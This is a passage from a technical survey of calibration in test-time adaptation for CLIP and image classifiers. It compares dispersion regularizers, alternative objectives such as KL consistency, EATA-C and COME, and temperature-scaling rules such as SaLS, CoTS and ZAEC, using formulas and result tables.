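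With ViT-B/16 on these datasets, the result is close to zero-shot CLIP in accuracy and ECE, despite the extra computation. One hypothesis is that the added terms work mainly by cancelling the adaptation. Yoon and colleagues saw text features bunch together under TPT, and a term that spreads them out might move them back toward their original positions.

Some of the rerun's figures fit this hypothesis. On eight of the eleven datasets, SoC's accuracy was within 0.3 points of zero-shot CLIP's. On EuroSAT, A-TPT matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy exactly, at 42.05%, and had an ECE of 7.11% instead of 7.10%. Its standard deviation over three seeds was 0.00 for both metrics, although each seed should produce different random views. AdamW's first step moves the prompt by roughly the same distance whatever the loss, so two opposing gradients can't easily explain such an exact match. The update more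 likely had no effect on that dataset, perhaps for a technical reason.

Other results don't fit. In Liang and colleagues' runs on Pets, SoC and zero-shot CLIP were almost equally accurate, but SoC's ECE was 1.83% and CLIP's was 4.45%. On textures, SoC was 1.5 points less accurate than zero-shot CLIP. Fillioux and colleagues' own tables show SoC gaining 0.7 points of accuracy over zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16 and 1.2 points with ViT-L/14. With ViT-L/14, SoC also beat TPT, 72.3% to 72.0%. SoC's lead over TPT came entirely from EuroSAT, but its gain over zero-shot CLIP is still about one point without that dataset.

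RN50 is the clearest counterexample. Liang and colleagues found that O-TPT and A-TPT kept more than 60% of TPT's two-point accuracy gain on this model, and that A-TPT's ECE was 4.55%, below zero-shot CLIP's 5.38%. The improvement in ECE came from EuroSAT. On the other ten datasets, A-TPT's ECE was about the same as zero-shot CLIP's, and its accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

Cancellation therefore describes some runs well and others poorly. Dataset averages can't show how common it is, because two models can have equal accuracy and ECE while giving different outputs on many images. A direct test would count the images on which the regularized model and zero-shot CLIP predict different classes or have clearly different confidences. Rescaling the output after ordinary prompt tuning avoids the loss of accuracy, since it doesn't change the predicted class.

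### Does separation lower confidence or raise it?

The C-TPT paper treats separation between classes as a cure for overconfidence. The SoC paper holds that too much separation causes it, and supports this with a mathematical bound. Let $\mu$ be the highest cosine similarity between any two of the $K$ text features. With CLIP's temperature of 0.01, Proposition 1 in the SoC paper asserts that the confidence for every image satisfies

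$$p_{\max} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-100(1-\mu)}}$$

Pushing the classes apart lowers $\mu$ and raises the right-hand side. Fillioux and colleagues conclude that O-TPT, which lowers $\mu$ more than SoC in a single step, makes the model more confident.

The bound is false. With ten classes and $\mu = 0.9$, it would put the model's confidence at 99.96% or higher. But if an image vector is equally similar to its two closest text features, those two classes have equal logits and so equal probabilities, and the model's confidence is at most 50%.

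The mistake is in the step of the proof that sets the image vector equal to the text feature of the predicted class and treats this as the worst case for confidence, which is actually a tie between classes. Setting the vectors equal makes the similarity to the predicted class 1 and the similarity to any other class at most $\mu$, which gives the formula. Real CLIP image vectors are also far from the text features, with similarities usually closer to 0.3 than to 1.

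A correct floor would not support the conclusion either. Raising the lowest value that confidence could take doesn't mean that confidence itself goes up.

The distances between text features don't determine confidence. In the example from the first section, an image has similarities of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25 to three class descriptions, which gives a confidence of 67%. Those similarities fix only the component of each text feature that points along the image vector. The remaining components can be almost parallel, in which case the text features have cosine similarities of nearly 1, or perpendicular, in which case the similarities are about 0.07. The confidence is 67% either way. The distance between two text features does limit the gap between their logits, but at a cosine similarity of 0.8 the limit is 63, far more than near-certainty requires.

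Both explanations rest on measurements rather than proof, and several of the measurements favor separation. Besides the correlation across templates, Sharifdeen and colleagues found that adding C-TPT's term to O-TPT lowered ECE by 0.2 to 0.8 points on all three datasets they tried. Their reliability diagrams also show that C-TPT is underconfident on Food101, so a method that spreads the features can bring confidence down too far.

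Other results support the SoC paper's concern. Fillioux and colleagues grouped wrong predictions on EuroSAT by the pair of classes involved and found O-TPT overconfident on the pairs with the most similar descriptions. Their ViT-L/14 reliability diagrams for flowers, aircraft and satellite images show clear overconfidence under O-TPT and much less under SoC. SoC's advantage is weaker on the smaller ViT-B/16. In Liang and colleagues' runs with that model, SoC had a lower ECE than O-TPT on six of the eleven datasets and a higher one on five.

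Fillioux and colleagues' experiment with two gradient steps is ambiguous evidence for their theory, though they take it as support. The second step raised average ECE from 7.7% to 10.8% for O-TPT and from 5.4% to 6.6% for SoC. But the largest increase, from 10.0% to 14.4%, was for C-TPT, which has no orthogonality term. The simplest explanation is that a second step of entropy minimization sharpens the predictions further and that SoC happens to offset this best.

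Average similarity also does not reliably predict which method will be better calibrated. On ImageNetV2, Ahamed and colleagues found that O-TPT's text features had a lower average similarity than A-TPT's, so they were more spread out, yet O-TPT's ECE was higher (3.97% versus 2.96%). They attribute this to A-TPT's similarities varying less from image to image.

Adding one of these terms reliably lowers ECE below TPT's level when tuning starts from "a photo of a", but the evidence doesn't establish that separating the class descriptions is the reason. AdamW's step has a nearly fixed length, so any term strong enough to turn it away from the direction that sharpens predictions might have a similar effect. Testing a term unrelated to separation would be a useful control.

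### Choosing the weight without labels

Each method depends on the weight $\lambda$, and the published settings differ between the two groups of datasets.

| Method | Weight on the eleven datasets | Weight on the ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|
| C-TPT | 50 | 20 |
| O-TPT | 18 | 2 |
| A-TPT | 80 | 10 |
| SoC | 30 | 14 |

The weights can't be compared between methods because the terms they multiply have different scales. C-TPT's dispersion can't exceed 1. O-TPT's penalty, if read as a sum over all matrix entries, has 90 off-diagonal entries for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand, so the same weight can have very different effects on different datasets. SoC averages over pairs and scales its weight by the ratio of the two losses to keep their balance steady.

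A larger weight generally improves calibration but lowers accuracy, and measuring both requires labels. Ahamed and colleagues chose a weight of 80 after ablation studies, which compare settings by their accuracy and ECE. They list the difficulty of tuning $\lambda$ without labeled data as a limitation and note that a single value may not suit every image. Fillioux and colleagues varied SoC's weight from 10 to 50, and most settings gave better accuracy and better calibration than O-TPT, so the choice may not need to be precise.

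The change of weight for the ImageNet variants is harder to defend as a rule an operator could follow. ImageNet is one of the eleven datasets, and ImageNetV2 is a re-collected version of it. The two have identical class descriptions and very similar photographs, but C-TPT uses a weight of 50 on ImageNet and 20 on ImageNetV2, and A-TPT uses 80 and 10. Someone adapting CLIP to a new stream of photographs of those classes could not tell from the images which value to use.

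The published weights also fit the starting prompt "a photo of a" better than others. When Liang and colleagues started A-TPT from seven other templates on the ImageNet variants, its ECE ranged from 5.1% to 10.3%, while zero-shot CLIP's stayed between 4.2% and 6.5%. With starting prompts trained by CoOp, ECE on the eleven datasets was 5.61% for SoC, 8.43% for O-TPT, 9.29% for A-TPT and 10.56% for C-TPT. These are all well below TPT's 17.46%, but only SoC came within two points of the level the same methods reach from the standard prompt.

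## Replacing or restraining the entropy objective

Dispersion terms counteract TPT's entropy loss without removing it. Choi and colleagues argue that this addresses the loss's side effects but not their cause. They and several other groups have instead changed the objective that the model minimizes. Without labels, each new objective needs some other evidence that a prediction's confidence is justified, such as agreement between predictions for altered copies of an image.

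### Matching the original image to its altered views

Let $p$ be the prediction for the original image and $\bar{p}$ the average prediction over its altered views. TPT lowers the entropy of $\bar{p}$ but reports $p$. Choi and colleagues minimize the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from one to the other, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k \bar{p}_k \log \frac{\bar{p}_k}{p_k} = H(\bar{p}, p) - H(\bar{p}), \qquad H(\bar{p}, p) = -\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log p_k$$

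The cross-entropy $H(\bar{p}, p)$ pulls the original prediction toward the classes that have high probability across the views. Subtracting $H(\bar{p})$ matters because gradients flow through both distributions. Cross-entropy alone reaches zero only when both put all their probability on the same class, so minimizing it would still push both toward certainty. With the subtraction, the loss is zero whenever the two distributions match, however uncertain they are.

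Suppose the averaged views give the cat, dog and fox probabilities from earlier, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the original image gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The cross-entropy is 1.21 and the entropy of the average is 0.90, so the loss is the difference, 0.31. The derivative with respect to the original image's logit $k$ is $p_k - \bar{p}_k$. A step of size 1 therefore lowers the "cat" logit by 0.30 and raises the other two, and confidence falls from 90% to 85%. An entropy step on the same prediction would have raised it. If the views conflicted more, the target would be softer and the step would lower the "cat" logit further.

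Before averaging, each view's logits are divided by a temperature that depends on that view's confidence $\alpha_i$:

$$T_i = T_{\max} - (T_{\max} - T_{\min})\,\alpha_i$$

Choi and colleagues limit the temperature to between 0.1 and 10, so it equals 1 at a confidence of 91%. A view with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a temperature of 4.06, which changes them to 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. A view with 97% confidence gets a temperature of 0.40 and becomes almost certain. So uncertain views mainly flatten the target, and a few very confident ones determine which class it favors.

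The table gives their results with CLIP ViT-B/16 on ten specialized datasets and the four ImageNet variants.

| Method | Accuracy, ten datasets | ECE, ten datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | ECE, ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.41% | 4.67% | 57.18% | 5.04% |
| TPT | 64.62% | 11.67% | 59.95% | 11.99% |
| C-TPT | 64.48% | 5.32% | 59.55% | 5.82% |
| O-TPT | 64.12% | 4.46% | 57.82% | 4.88% |
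| KL objective | 65.71% | 3.65% | 59.64% | 3.55% |

The KL objective beats TPT's accuracy on the ten datasets and comes within 0.3 points of it on the ImageNet variants, with less than a third of TPT's ECE in both cases. The size of the improvement is less certain because it depends on the baseline. The zero-shot and TPT figures for the ten datasets match those Yoon and colleagues published, but Choi and colleagues' own ablation, without either new component, starts from 64.52% accuracy and 9.80% ECE. From that baseline, ECE fell by about six points instead of eight. The KL loss alone reached 64.97% accuracy and 6.18% ECE, and the per-view temperatures alone reached 64.77% and 8.70%. Only the combination had a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP.

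The method's ECE was lower than O-TPT's on five of the ten datasets and higher on the other five. On EuroSAT, the method's ECE was 9.56%, higher than zero-shot CLIP's 7.40%.

The KL objective differs most clearly from TPT's in its effect on entropy. TPT sharpened both right and wrong predictions, while the KL objective lowered entropy by 0.25 on right predictions and raised it by 0.14 on wrong ones. On DTD, mean confidence was 73% for right answers and 36% for wrong ones. With an accuracy of 47%, average confidence was about 53%, so the model was still about six points overconfident.

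On the same dataset, the dispersion of the text features was 0.50, compared with 0.47 for O-TPT and 0.32 for TPT, although the loss has no dispersion term. This fits the suspicion that high dispersion can accompany good calibration without causing it.

Starting from prompts trained by CoOp, which weakened the dispersion methods, harmed the KL objective less. With those prompts, TPT had an ECE of 18.36% and O-TPT 7.91%, while the KL objective had 4.63% at almost the same accuracy.

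### Agreement with a smaller copy of the network

EATA-C, introduced in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, applies a similar idea to ordinary classifiers. It separates model uncertainty, which adaptation can reduce, from data uncertainty, which no update can remove.

To estimate model uncertainty, EATA-C randomly skips some of the network's layers and compares the resulting sub-network with the full network. With $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{sub}}$ as their predictions and a constant $r$, the loss is

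$$\mathcal{L}_c = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{sub}} \,\|\, p_{\text{fuse}}\bigr), \qquad p_{\text{fuse}} = \frac{p_{\text{full}} + (1-r)\,p_{\text{sub}}}{2-r}$$

The gradient does not pass through the full network's prediction, so the update moves the sub-network's prediction toward it. The two networks share normalization scales and shifts, so the update changes the full network too. Like the KL objective for CLIP, this loss is zero whenever the two predictions agree, regardless of their confidence.

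EATA-C has a separate term for data uncertainty, which lowers the sub-network's entropy when the two networks predict the same class and raises it when they don't. The method therefore still minimizes entropy, but only on images where the networks agree. It also keeps EATA's filters and its penalty on changes to important weights.

On the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C, the results were as follows.

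| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | ViT accuracy | ViT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 17.88% | 12.64% | 39.84% | 7.48% |
| Tent | 43.11% | 8.46% | 53.92% | 8.78% |
| EATA | 48.36% | 14.28% | 62.57% | 14.63% |
| EATA-C | 49.48% | 5.74% | 66.65% | 5.14% |

The setup favored Tent by resetting it to the original model before each corruption, while EATA and EATA-C adapted through all 15 without a reset. On ResNet-50, re-estimating the normalization statistics alone gave an even lower ECE of 2.72%, but an accuracy of only 33.70%. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, EATA-C raised the vision transformer's accuracy from 52.5% to 64.2% and cut its ECE from 5.0% to 3.9%. Tent reached an accuracy of 54.2% and an ECE of 7.4%.

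### Closing off the scaling route

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *COME*, keep the entropy loss but change the distribution it acts on. They treat a classifier's output as an amount of evidence for each class. With negative logits set to zero, let $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$ and $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$. Each class then gets a belief $b_k$, and what remains is a separate uncertainty $u$:

$$b_k = \frac{\alpha_k - 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad u + \sum_k b_k = 1$$

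The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities that is broad when the total evidence is small. COME minimizes the entropy of the beliefs and $u$ together, so shifting weight to $u$ ("unknown") can lower the loss, as can shifting it to a class.

This had almost no effect by itself, because a trained network usually gives its top class far more belief than it leaves for $u$, and minimizing the loss widens that gap. The more important part of COME is a constraint on the length of the logit vector. The method divides the logits by their length, then multiplies them by the same length but blocks the gradient through that multiplier. The gradient therefore no longer pushes an image's logits to grow longer, which would lower entropy without changing any prediction.

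Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on the worst corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy (Tent) | 52.8% | 10.6% |
| Dirichlet entropy | 52.7% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary entropy with fixed logit length | 60.9% | 25.5% |
| Dirichlet entropy with fixed logit length | 61.2% | 51.7% |

Nearly all the average gain came from the constraint, though the worst case needed both parts.

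The paper's theoretical argument for calibration is weaker. It states that if $u$ stays within $\delta$ of its original value $u_0$, then

$$p_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-K/(u_0-\delta)}}$$

Since $u_0$ cannot exceed 1, the exponential is at most $e^{-K}$. For 1,000 classes that is practically zero, and the cap is 100% for every image. The proof goes wrong by using $\log S$ where the definition of $u$ has $S$. The definition does give a useful cap. Every $\alpha_k$ is at least 1, so the $K-1$ losing classes hold at least $K-1$ of the total, and

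$$p_{\max} \le 1 - \frac{K-1}{S} = 1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,u$$

With 1,000 classes, an uncertainty $u$ of 0.2 would limit confidence to about 80%. But fixing the length of the logit vector does not fix $u$, because vectors of the same length can give very different totals depending on how their values are spread across the classes.

Zhang and colleagues do not report ECE. They show that confidence stays lower than under Tent as the stream continues, but lower confidence may still not match accuracy. They also acknowledge that anchoring uncertainty to the original network may work less well when that network is already overconfident, which is common on corrupted images.

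### Energy, feature statistics and ranking

CRETTA, by Han and colleagues, drops entropy and uses energy, a score computed from the logits as $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. A low energy means that the model treats the input as typical of its data. Each test image $x_t$ is paired with a stored image $x_s$, usually from the training set. With $E_0$ the energy under the original model and $\sigma$ the logistic function,

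$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[E_0(x_t) - E_0(x_s)\bigr] - \beta\bigl[E(x_t) - E(x_s)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The loss falls when adaptation lowers the test image's energy relative to the stored image's. Once that has happened, the updates shrink.

This loss does not use a predicted class, but lowering the energy still raises confidence. The derivative of $E$ with respect to $z_k$ is $-p_k$, so lowering the energy raises the most probable class's logit the most. For the cat prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a step of size 1 raises confidence to 68%, as the entropy step did. The loss also raises the stored image's energy, which lowers each of its logits in proportion to the class's probability and softens its prediction. The model uses the same parameters for both images, so these effects partly cancel.

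The ablation supports this. Without the stored images, CRETTA's ECE on severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 11.61%, worse than Tent's 8.93%. With them it was 7.99%. Full CRETTA also had lower ECE than Tent on CIFAR-10 (4.15% against 5.49%) and TinyImageNet (13.52% against 13.82%), and lower classification error on all three datasets. These gains are modest, but they put CRETTA's ECE slightly below that of updating the normalization statistics alone, whereas Tent's was never below it. On PACS, both methods remained badly miscalibrated, with an accuracy of 54.86% and an ECE of 35.99% for CRETTA, compared with 53.83% and 43.23% for Tent.

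The stored images are also a practical drawback, since fully test-time adaptation does not allow access to training data. Adapting with a buffer of 1% of the training set was nearly as accurate as with 10%, and CIFAR-100 images worked almost as well as CIFAR-10 images for a CIFAR-10 model.

Amin and Kim's certainty regularizer trains the model on its own predicted labels, but adjusts the confidence of those labels according to the entropy of the backbone (the part that computes features) and the length of the logit vector. In the first version of their work, they propose that a network should take account of how familiar an input is. The regularizer brought EfficientNet's ECE on Home Office down to about a third of its value with Tent.

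Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, use an ordering instead. Their method, REM, hides the parts of an image that a vision transformer attends to most, for example 10% and then 20% of it. Hiding more of the object should make the prediction less accurate and more uncertain. A consistency loss moves the prediction for each masked image toward the one for a less masked version. A ranking loss acts only when a less masked image has higher entropy than a more masked one, and then lowers the entropy of the clearer image:

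$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; H(p_i) - H(p_j) + m\bigr)$$

where image $j$ has more hidden than image $i$, and $m$ is a margin that the team set to zero. A clear image can therefore stay uncertain as long as its masked versions are more so. But neither term ever raises the clear image's entropy, and as the consistency loss sharpens the masked predictions, the ranking loss can start pushing again. REM slows the sharpening and does not remove it. On ImageNet-C, ECE was 5.3% for the unadapted model, 12.6% for Tent and 8.7% for REM, with accuracies of 44.2%, 49.0% and 60.8%.

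### When agreement is not evidence

Each of these signals can point the wrong way.

| Method | Sign that confidence is deserved | When the sign misleads |
|---|---|---|
| KL objective | Altered views give similar, confident predictions | Every crop contains the same misleading cue |
| EATA-C | The full network and a sub-network predict the same class | Shared weights produce shared mistakes |
| REM | Hiding the object raises entropy | The masked region was not what identified the object |
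| COME | The network's logits were already large | The original network was overconfident |
| CRETTA, Amin and Kim's regularizer | The input looks familiar to the network | A familiar-looking image gets the wrong class |

Agreement is the most direct of these signals, but it measures stability, and a model can be consistently wrong. Nearly every crop of a satellite photo of annual crop land shows the same field, so if CLIP mistakes the field for permanent crop land, it will tend to repeat the mistake across image crops. This may partly explain why the KL objective did worst on EuroSAT.

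Suppose a model is right on 65% of images, and its views agree on 90% of the images it gets right and on half of those it gets wrong. The model is then right on 77% of the images where the views agree and on 27% of the others, so the correct confidence when the views agree is 77%. EATA-C's entropy term keeps pushing confidence on these images toward 100%. The KL loss stops at the confidence of the averaged views, which is a better rule if the views are calibrated. Its per-view temperatures partly undo this advantage by raising the confidence of any view already above 91%.

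Other consistency methods have had poor calibration. CoTTA trains a network to match the predictions of a copy whose weights are a running average of its own. In the EATA-C comparison, it had an ECE of 27.59% with the vision transformer, almost four times the unadapted model's. MEMO, which minimizes the entropy of the average prediction over altered views much as TPT does, had 35.63%. A network's recent weights provide a poor independent check on its predictions, and agreement between views does not protect calibration when an entropy loss then sharpens the averaged prediction.

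Agreement has better support as a measure of accuracy over a whole dataset. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that, after adaptation, estimates based on how often models agree predict accuracy on shifted data with high precision. Different models can make different mistakes, and errors on individual images average out over a dataset, but neither of these helps when one network has to judge one image.

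### Does the accuracy gain depend on the entropy loss?

One could object that adaptation works because of entropy minimization, so a better-calibrated loss must lose accuracy. The survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) cites a proof that entropy is the most suitable adaptation loss for a model trained with cross-entropy.

EATA-C's ablation is the best evidence against the objection. On ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, the consistency loss alone reached an accuracy of 65.6% and an ECE of 3.3%. The signed entropy term alone reached an accuracy of 53.4%, close to Tent's, and an ECE of 4.1%. Together they reached 65.9% and 2.5%. Most of the gain over Tent therefore came from a loss that doesn't directly reward certainty.

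EATA-C used a learning rate of 0.1 for this network and Tent used 0.001, which confounds the comparison. Part of EATA-C's advantage may be that the consistency loss tolerates larger steps. When the team varied the learning rate and the number of steps on images with Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy fell as low as 1% in some settings, while the best accuracy with the consistency loss rose from 55.8% with one step to 58.6% with five.

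In COME's ablation, removing the entropy loss's reward for longer logits raised Tent's accuracy by eight points. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that longer logits widen the margin between the top two classes but increase its sensitivity to small changes in the image by the same factor, so the image's own prediction becomes no more robust. Meanwhile, the update interferes with predictions on other images.

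These experiments don't rule out a weaker version of the objection, because none of them shows that a model can gain as much accuracy without any sharpening. The KL objective still lowers entropy on right answers, REM's consistency loss lowers it indirectly, and EATA-C and COME keep an entropy term. On the ImageNet variants, TPT was still slightly more accurate than the KL objective, mainly because of ImageNet-Sketch, where TPT reached 47.5%, the KL objective 46.18%, and zero-shot CLIP 46.1%.

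But higher accuracy doesn't always bring more overconfidence. In REM's comparison on ImageNet-C, every adapted model had a higher ECE than the unadapted one. Among the adapted models, REM had both the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE.

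## Temperature scaling after adaptation

Temperature scaling is simpler than changing the adaptation objective: it lets the model adapt as usual, then divides the logits by a temperature. This doesn't change the predicted class, so it preserves the full accuracy gain from adaptation, unlike the dispersion methods. Choosing the temperature without labels is difficult.

### Fitting one temperature on labeled data

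The standard method, from Guo and colleagues, takes $n$ held-out examples with logit vectors $z_i$ and true classes $y_i$, and picks the single temperature that minimizes the negative log-likelihood:

$$T^\star = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

Every later prediction uses $T^\star$. Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the test data and that the network's parameters stay fixed. Test-time adaptation violates the first assumption because it is used on data from a different distribution, for which the operator has no labels. Online methods also violate the second because they keep changing the parameters.

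In the simplified stream from the third section, a fixed temperature becomes too low as the model adapts. Each update multiplied all the logits by a growing factor, so the correct temperature rose from 1.32 after the first update to 2.45 after the fifth. Keeping it at 1.32 would reduce the confidence after the fifth update from 84% to only 76%, when accuracy is 60%.

A fixed temperature is more likely to work with TPT, which starts over for each image. Following a suggestion by LeVine and colleagues (2023) that one temperature can work for CLIP across datasets and prompts, Yoon and colleagues fitted a temperature on TPT's logits for the whole labeled ImageNet test set and applied it to the other datasets. This lowered TPT's ECE, but C-TPT, which uses no labels, had a still lower ECE on most datasets and on average.

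A single temperature also can't suit every dataset when adaptation harms calibration more on some than on others. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/16, a temperature fitted on labeled source data cut TPT's average ECE on eleven datasets from 9.31% to 6.31%. It also lowered the average for TDA, the online method that stores earlier images, but raised ECE on five of the eleven datasets. On ImageNet-R, it raised TDA's ECE from 1.50% to 10.95%, presumably by softening predictions that needed no correction.

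Temperature scaling gives its least stable results when ordinary classifiers are adapted online. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* reports ECE for five adaptation methods on two ResNets after scaling with a temperature fitted on the original validation data. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE was between 6% and 36% when each stream contained one type of corruption, and between 45% and 61% when the corruption kept changing. In most cases, accuracy fell much less than ECE rose. The comparison leaves out unscaled predictions, so it shows that the temperature was unreliable but not whether it improved or worsened calibration.

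### Matching the range of the logits

Several methods set the temperature without labels by comparing each adapted prediction with the unadapted model's prediction for the same image. They compute a new temperature for every image, so it doesn't matter that the adapted model keeps changing. The comparison adds little computation to TPT, which already classifies the image with the original prompt. An online method that updates the network itself would have to keep a frozen copy of the original and run it on every image.

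The earliest of these is SaLS (sample-adaptive logit scaling), which Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, based on the range of the logits, the largest minus the smallest. With $R(z) = \max_k z_k - \min_k z_k$, SaLS replaces the adapted logits $z$ by

$$z' = \frac{R(z^{\text{ZS}})}{R(z)}\,\bigl(z - \min_k z_k\bigr) + \min_k z_k^{\text{ZS}}$$

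where $z^{\text{ZS}}$ are the zero-shot logits. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on the softmax, so this is temperature scaling with $T = R(z)/R(z^{\text{ZS}})$. If adaptation has doubled the range, SaLS divides by two.

Murugesan and colleagues chose the logit range because the length of the logit vector, to which earlier work attributed overconfidence in ordinary classifiers, didn't explain CLIP's overconfidence. Their adapted models had shorter logit vectors than zero-shot CLIP but were worse calibrated. For example, if CLIP's logits go from 27, 26 and 25 to 26, 24 and 22, the vector's length falls from 45.1 to 41.7 while confidence rises from 67% to 87%. CLIP's logits are all well above zero, so the vector's length mostly reflects their overall level, while confidence depends only on the differences between them.

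The range depends on only one gap, the one between the highest and lowest logits, which usually has little effect on confidence. Suppose there is a fourth class with a logit of 15, far too low to affect confidence noticeably, so the range is 12. Adaptation adds 1 to the top logit, and confidence rises from 67% to 84%. The range is now 13, the temperature is 1.08, and SaLS brings confidence back only to 82%. SaLS can also lower confidence when adaptation hasn't raised it. If adaptation leaves the top three logits unchanged and lowers the fourth from 15 to 10, confidence is still 67%, but SaLS divides the logits by 1.42, which lowers confidence to 58%.

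This probably explains why SaLS recovers so little. With RN50 on eleven datasets, it lowered TPT's ECE from 11.27% to 9.26%, while zero-shot CLIP's was 5.04%. On textures, ECE was still 21.09% after SaLS, compared with 8.60% without adaptation. Murugesan and colleagues also tried enforcing the range during the tuning step, either with a penalty or by normalizing the logits inside the loss. ECE was similar (9.58% and 10.57%), but both versions lost a little accuracy.

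Murugesan and colleagues also tested smaller target ranges on the four ImageNet variants. Matching the full zero-shot range gave TPT an ECE of 16.74%, half the range gave 25.15%, and a quarter gave 40.7%. TPT's accuracy on these datasets is about 44%, so at a quarter of the range its confidence must have been close to zero. They take this as a warning against shrinking the range too far. The results also suggest that the best target lies between half the range and the full range, because the full range corrects too little and half corrects too much.

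### Matching confidence or entropy

CoTS (confidence-based temperature scaling), from Liang and colleagues, matches the confidence directly. It uses the altered copies of the image that TPT has already made, keeping a set $\Omega$ of about six with the lowest entropy after adaptation and leaving out the original image. With $\mathcal{A}_i(x)$ the $i$-th altered view of image $x$, it looks for the temperature that brings TPT's confidence on these views closest to zero-shot CLIP's:

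$$T^\star = \arg\min_{T} \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{i \in \Omega} \Bigl( \max_k p_k^{\text{TPT}}(\mathcal{A}_i(x); T) - \max_k p_k^{\text{ZS}}(\mathcal{A}_i(x)) \Bigr)^2$$

CoTS finds $T^\star$ with a 50-step optimization, then divides the original image's logits by it. This added 0.053 seconds per image to TPT's 0.192 seconds on the texture dataset.

If CoTS used only the original image, without the altered views, it would report the same confidences as the replacement test described earlier, though as part of one coherent distribution. This is because the top probability falls smoothly from 1 toward $1/K$ as the temperature rises, so on a single view some temperature always makes TPT's confidence equal zero-shot CLIP's.

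In the ablation, CoTS had a higher ECE than plain replacement when its temperature was fitted on the original image alone, probably because 50 steps did not always reach the matching temperature. Using the six altered views gave the lowest ECE of the settings tested, plausibly because the views show how much TPT sharpened this image's predictions in general. Dividing by that amount removes the sharpening without forcing the original image's confidence to equal zero-shot CLIP's.

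ZAEC (zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration), from Jiang and colleagues, compares entropy, which depends on the whole distribution, and only acts if adaptation has lowered it:

$$T^\star = \begin{cases} \min\{T \ge 1 : H(\text{softmax}(z/T)) = H(p^{\text{ZS}})\} & \text{if } H(p) < H(p^{\text{ZS}}) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z$ and $p$ are the adapted logits and probabilities. The second section showed that multiplying the logits by a growing factor lowers entropy steadily unless all logits are equal. Dividing them therefore raises entropy steadily, toward $\log K$, and exactly one temperature restores the zero-shot value. ZAEC finds it by repeatedly halving an interval.

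Jiang and colleagues prove that temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within an image. For any positive $T$, $z_a > z_b$ implies $z_a/T > z_b/T$, and the softmax preserves that order. The proof does not cover whether one image stays more confident than another, which the next section discusses. Jiang and colleagues also show that, among temperature-scaled versions of the adapted prediction whose entropy is at least the zero-shot value, ZAEC's output is the closest to the adapted prediction by KL divergence.

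### The three rules on one prediction

The table uses example zero-shot logits of 2, 1 and 0 and assumes that adaptation raises the first to 4. It applies each rule to this single view, so the confidence row leaves out CoTS's averaging over altered views.

| Prediction | Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, logits 2, 1, 0 | none | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Adapted, logits 4, 1, 0 | none | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.27 |
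| Adapted, range matched | 2.0 | 0.74, 0.16, 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Adapted, confidence matched | 2.5 | 0.67, 0.20, 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Adapted, entropy matched | 2.3 | 0.69, 0.19, 0.12 | 0.83 |

The logit range has doubled from 2 to 4, so SaLS divides the logits by 2, and the corrected prediction stays more confident than the zero-shot one. Matching the zero-shot confidence takes a higher temperature, which raises the entropy above its zero-shot value because the second and third classes now share their probability more evenly. Matching the entropy takes a temperature between these two.

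Which row is best calibrated depends on how often such answers are correct after adaptation, which the example doesn't show and none of the rules can use. If adaptation has made the first class more likely to be correct, 0.74 could be the best calibrated of the three. Range matching also looks better than it is here because, with only three classes, the lowest logit still has a noticeable probability.

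### Results with CLIP

Liang and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-B/16. The table includes E-CoTS, a version that also averages predictions over views.

| Method | Accuracy, eleven datasets | ECE, eleven datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | ECE, ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.95% | 4.33% | 57.22% | 4.98% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% | 60.74% | 11.90% |
| TPT with SaLS | 65.20% | 9.94% | 60.74% | 10.98% |
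| TPT with CoTS | 65.19% | 4.28% | 60.74% | 5.30% |
| TPT with E-CoTS | 65.22% | 4.31% | 62.95% | 5.38% |

On the eleven datasets, CoTS removes essentially all the calibration error that TPT added and keeps all of TPT's accuracy. Among the dispersion methods, SoC reached the same ECE but lost TPT's accuracy gain. CoTS also removes most of the calibration error that other adaptation methods add. It cut ECE from 16.79% to 4.87% for TPS, from 28.60% to 9.82% for TTL, which adjusts the image encoder, and from 6.78% to 4.95% for the online method TDA.

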